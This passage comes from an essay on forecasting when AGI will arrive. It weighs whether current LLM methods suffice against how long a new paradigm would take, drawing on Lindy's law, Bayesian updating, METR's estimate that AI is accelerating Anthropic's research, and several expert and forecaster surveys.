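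The formula works only if "new paradigm" keeps the same meaning throughout. Some people would call the reasoning models of 2024 a new paradigm, and others would call them improved LLMs. Under the first, broader meaning, w is lower, but F2 should be much higher, since changes of that size have happened about every two years. A forecaster can easily slip between the two meanings, using the broad one to argue that AGI needs a new paradigm and the narrow one to argue that new paradigms take decades.

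### How long would a new paradigm take?

Critics and supporters of scaling argue mostly about w, and few have tried to put a number on F2. Scott Alexander did so on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, using Lindy's law. The transformer is nine years old, so he puts the median wait for something equally important at nine more years. For a change as big as deep learning itself, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within about five.

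The law follows if the present is a random moment in the paradigm's life, so that the share of its life already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A nine-year-old paradigm then has a 50% chance of lasting at least nine more years, because that requires at most half its life to have passed. The same reasoning gives a 10% chance that transformers will still have no successor 81 years from now.

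A forecaster can test the rule on the past landmarks Alexander lists, which are multi-layer networks (1967), modern deep learning (2010) and transformers (2017). Someone using the rule in 1980 would have expected a median wait of 13 years, but the real wait was 30. In 2016 the rule would have given six years, but transformers arrived the next year. Large errors in both directions are normal for a rule that uses only the paradigm's age.

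The estimate also depends on whether you measure age in years or in research done. Suppose the amount of AI research doubles every three years (an invented rate). The field will then do as much work in the next 2.7 years as in the last nine, so measuring by research shortens the median wait from nine years to 2.7. Alexander gives a similar reason for treating nine years as an upper bound. But extra research shortens the wait only if some of it goes into alternatives, and he expects the leading laboratories not to risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. Even simple, useful ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. Steven Byrnes gives wheels on suitcases as one example in *Foom & Doom 1*.

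Four estimates of F2 for the end of 2035, nine years away, seem defensible. Lindy's law gives 50% if AGI follows as soon as the new paradigm appears. A three-year delay between the paradigm and AGI lowers that to 40%. The transformer came five years before ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat. Byrnes's range of 2030 to 2050, spread evenly, gives 25%. If AGI needs two new paradigms, one after the other, and each arrives at random with a median wait of nine years, the figure is about 15%.

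### Would progress resume where LLMs stopped?

Alexander's stronger claim is that if LLMs stop improving, progress will resume within a few months, from the same point and at the same rate. If he is right, a forecaster could extend the LLM trend without knowing whether LLMs can reach AGI.

The most recent change of method fits only half of this. Reasoning models started from the level LLMs had reached, but the leading score on Epoch AI's index then began to rise more than twice as fast. They could start at that level because they were LLMs with extra training. Alexander compares AI systems to species on an evolutionary tree and expects AGI to share at least neural networks, and probably deep learning, with today's chatbots. The further back the common ancestor is, the less a new system can reuse from LLMs, and one that shares only neural networks with them might have to learn everything from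 scratch.

Byrnes expects a jump instead. He points to a 2020 study of scaling laws that compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text. The two improved along different curves as they grew, and he sees no reason why a new paradigm should follow the transformers' curve. The study shows that the curve depends on the method, but not that the next curve will be as steep as Byrnes believes.

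Alexander's claim also depends on the right proposal already existing, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes both deny. The 43 years between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning show that a field can get stuck for much longer than a few months. If AGI needs a new paradigm, the LLM trend is therefore a poor guide to F2, which could be higher or lower than the trend suggests.

### An invented case for 2035

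Suppose there is an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2035 if current methods are enough. The table shows the overall probability for two values of w and two of F2. The numbers are only for illustration.

| Chance that current methods are enough (w) | Total if F2 = 0.5 | Total if F2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The top left figure, for instance, is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. A forecaster who becomes more doubtful about LLMs and cuts w from 0.7 to 0.3 lowers the total by 12 points if F2 is 0.5, and by 28 points if F2 is 0.1. For a forecaster who already doubts LLMs and puts w at 0.3, cutting F2 from 0.5 to 0.1 also lowers the total by 28 points.

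Two of the totals are 0.59, but they come from forecasters who would disagree about almost every assumption. One trusts LLMs and thinks a new paradigm would take very long, and the other distrusts LLMs and expects a replacement fairly soon. So a critic who persuades people that LLMs will fall short still has to argue separately that a new paradigm is far away.

The choice of w matters more for nearer dates. Lindy's law gives only a 25% chance that a successor to the transformer will exist by the end of 2029, and a short delay between that successor and AGI would bring F2 close to zero. Almost all the probability would then come from the first term.

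### Could AI find the missing ideas itself?

w and F2 are linked, although the formula has so far treated them as separate, because LLMs that can't become AGI might still help researchers discover what can. The best evidence on how much they help comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

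Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

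Few people expected this. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

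These findings are a good reason to raise F1, since they concern the improvement of current models, but they are weaker evidence about F2. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. It found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Reinforcement learning is also hard to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction, which is a large part of finding a new paradigm.

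Still, a modest speed-up could make a big difference to F2. In the earlier case, where AGI needs two new paradigms with a median wait of nine years each, F2 for 2035 rises from about 15% to about 40% if AI doubles the pace of the relevant research. If AGI needs three paradigms, it rises from about 3% to 16%. Tsvi doubts that AI will do more than double the pace, but even a doubling would undermine a very low F2. To justify one, a forecaster would have to expect that many ideas are missing or that AI will hardly speed up the search for them.

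### Demski's two timelines

In the 2025 exchange, Tsvi found it odd that Abram Demski expected a much lower chance of AGI in each later year if it didn't arrive within five years. Tsvi asked why the chance wouldn't stay at 10% each year, like drawing a ball from the same urn.

Demski answered that he was combining a short timeline and a long one, for two reasons. The first was his uncertainty about deep learning. In 2016 he had privately given a 50% chance that it could be the right paradigm, and he had expected any machine that talked as fluently as LLMs to understand more than they do. On his short timeline, today's systems are like the first aeroplanes, and the understanding he expected will come as the technology matures. On the long one, fluent conversation needed less intelligence than people thought, and today's systems lack important pieces.

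The second reason was that Demski expected growth in compute spending to slow after 2030, and perhaps after 2028. His forecast used a stricter standard than AGI, but the reasoning applies to AGI too.

A worked example shows how these reasons combine. Suppose w, the chance that current methods are enough, is 60%. If they are enough, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving each year; otherwise, the chance is 4% a year. The overall chance for the first year is then about 17%. After four years without AGI, the forecaster should lower w to 36%, which reduces the yearly chance to about 12% even though AI development has not slowed. If compute also stops growing and the 25% drops to 10%, the overall chance falls to about 6% a year.

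So a forecaster can reasonably expect AGI soon and also expect to become much more sceptical if it doesn't come. Demski adds that reaching 2030 without AGI would be weaker evidence against deep learning if progress had obviously been dramatic by then, because AGI might be only one more large training run away.

Two-part forecasts also have unstable medians. Demski mentioned that his median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Tsvi and only a few years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo. Suppose AGI arrives within six years if current methods are enough and otherwise in 10 to 60 years, with the probability spread evenly in each case. Lowering w from 55% to 45% then moves the median from about 5.5 years to 14.5, while the chance of AGI within nine years falls only from 55% to 45%. Asking such a forecaster for the probability of AGI by a few dates is usually more informative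 than asking for a median.

### What forecasters and surveyed experts expect

Recent forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they concern different things.

| Source, 2026 | What it covers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
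| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Expert panel, April and May | AGI, as judged by the panel's members | Median of 2050 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present the AI Futures Project's forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much. They combined METR's two estimates and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of such AI researchers before 2029.

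They then tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a date between July and September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's findings, the median was February 2027. All these methods extend trends in present AI, and none has a separate term for a missing paradigm. Apart from any correction the group makes in its overall judgement, the forecast is nearly equivalent to setting w to 1, so Tsvi or Byrnes could accept all its measurements and still reject its dates.

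The group has revised its forecasts often. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. The median moved partly because of new data and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and added estimates based on programmers' productivity and company revenue.

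The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody can score this prediction because the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich does score his own predictions each year. Of the previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

The estimate of 2050 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Lee reports that LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the panel gave dates assuming that more than half its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. So the experts could expect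 the technology itself somewhat earlier. They answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and the mathematical results of the autumn.

One can't work out w from a forecaster's probability of AGI by a single date. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and puts F1 at 0.9 could have a w of one half and an F2 of 0.1, or a w of one third and an F2 of 0.3. Surveys would be more useful in this debate if they had separate questions on whether current methods are enough and how long a replacement would take. A median also hides disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions to differences between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

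So far, slow forecasts have the worse record. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came within about a year. Spreading the 60% evenly over fifteen years gives the first year only 4%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, although critics had said they repeated company hype.

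This record is a good reason to correct the slower forecasts, at least for measurable abilities. It is less clear that the correction should extend to AGI. People who underestimate how fast models improve at programming will set F1 too low, but they may still be right about what LLMs can never do.

### How much should new evidence change w?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. For an observation E:

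new odds = old odds × P(E if current methods are enough) / P(E if AGI needs a new paradigm)

Demski expected the LLMs of 2027 to resemble a smart PhD student about as closely as GPT-4 resembled a smart high-school student, including some of the habits of thought behind original work. He thought Tsvi expected them to have more or less memorised the research papers but still be unable to write a new one. A forecaster could base E on Demski's prediction and define it as researchers in some field using, by the end of 2027, a concept that an LLM formed by itself. The forecaster might give E a 50% chance if current methods are enough and 10% if they aren't. If w starts at 50%, or odds of 1, seeing E would multiply the odds by five and raise w to 83%. If E didn't happen, the odds would fall to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and w to 36%.

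If F1 is 0.8 and F2 is 0.1, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 would rise from 45% to 68% in the first case and fall to 35% in the second. The forecaster considers the first case 30% likely, so the weighted average is still about 45% (0.3 × 68 + 0.7 × 35 ≈ 45). The average has to match the current forecast, because anyone who expects future evidence to raise their forecast on average should raise it now.

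Surprise alone is no reason to change w. METR's estimate of the acceleration surprised supporters of scaling too. If they had given it a 4% chance and a critic had given it 2%, it would only double the odds on the scaling view and move w from 50% to 67%. If both had given it 4%, w shouldn't change, although F1 should. Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Epoch's index, Anthropic's version of it and METR's time horizons all measure many of the same models on mostly checkable tasks. Three independent observations that each doubled the odds would multiply them by eight, but three overlapping ones might do little more than double them.

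The next table lists some observations that supporters and critics of the scaling view should expect to turn out differently.

| Test | If current methods are enough | If AGI needs a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| METR's staff judge AI evaluations that models designed | Each generation produces more useful ones | Few are useful, even as programming improves |
| Models work in a field that lacks good concepts | Researchers adopt concepts that LLMs formed alone | LLMs supply solutions and techniques, and people supply the concepts |
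| A deployed model keeps learning for months at work that is hard to grade | It improves and keeps its old skills | Errors build up until developers step in |
| Developers train an LLM on several hundred times less text | It matches the LLMs of 2025 | It remains far behind |
| AI tries to found and grow a large company alone | It succeeds | People have to keep assigning tasks and correcting its course |
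| Researchers train systems unlike LLMs from scratch | LLMs stay ahead | One learns a wide range of skills with little compute |

The last test would affect F2 even more than w. A new kind of system that learned broadly from little compute would mean that an alternative to LLMs would arrive soon, though it wouldn't prove that LLMs can't reach AGI.

Better scores on programming tests or more proofs of famous conjectures would now be only weak evidence for either view. Critics have had to accept that LLMs can produce both, so neither is much less likely on their view than on the scaling view. METR's test of evaluation design may give an answer soonest, because METR can repeat it on each new model. In November 2026 models produced no useful designs, so even a few from the next models would be informative.
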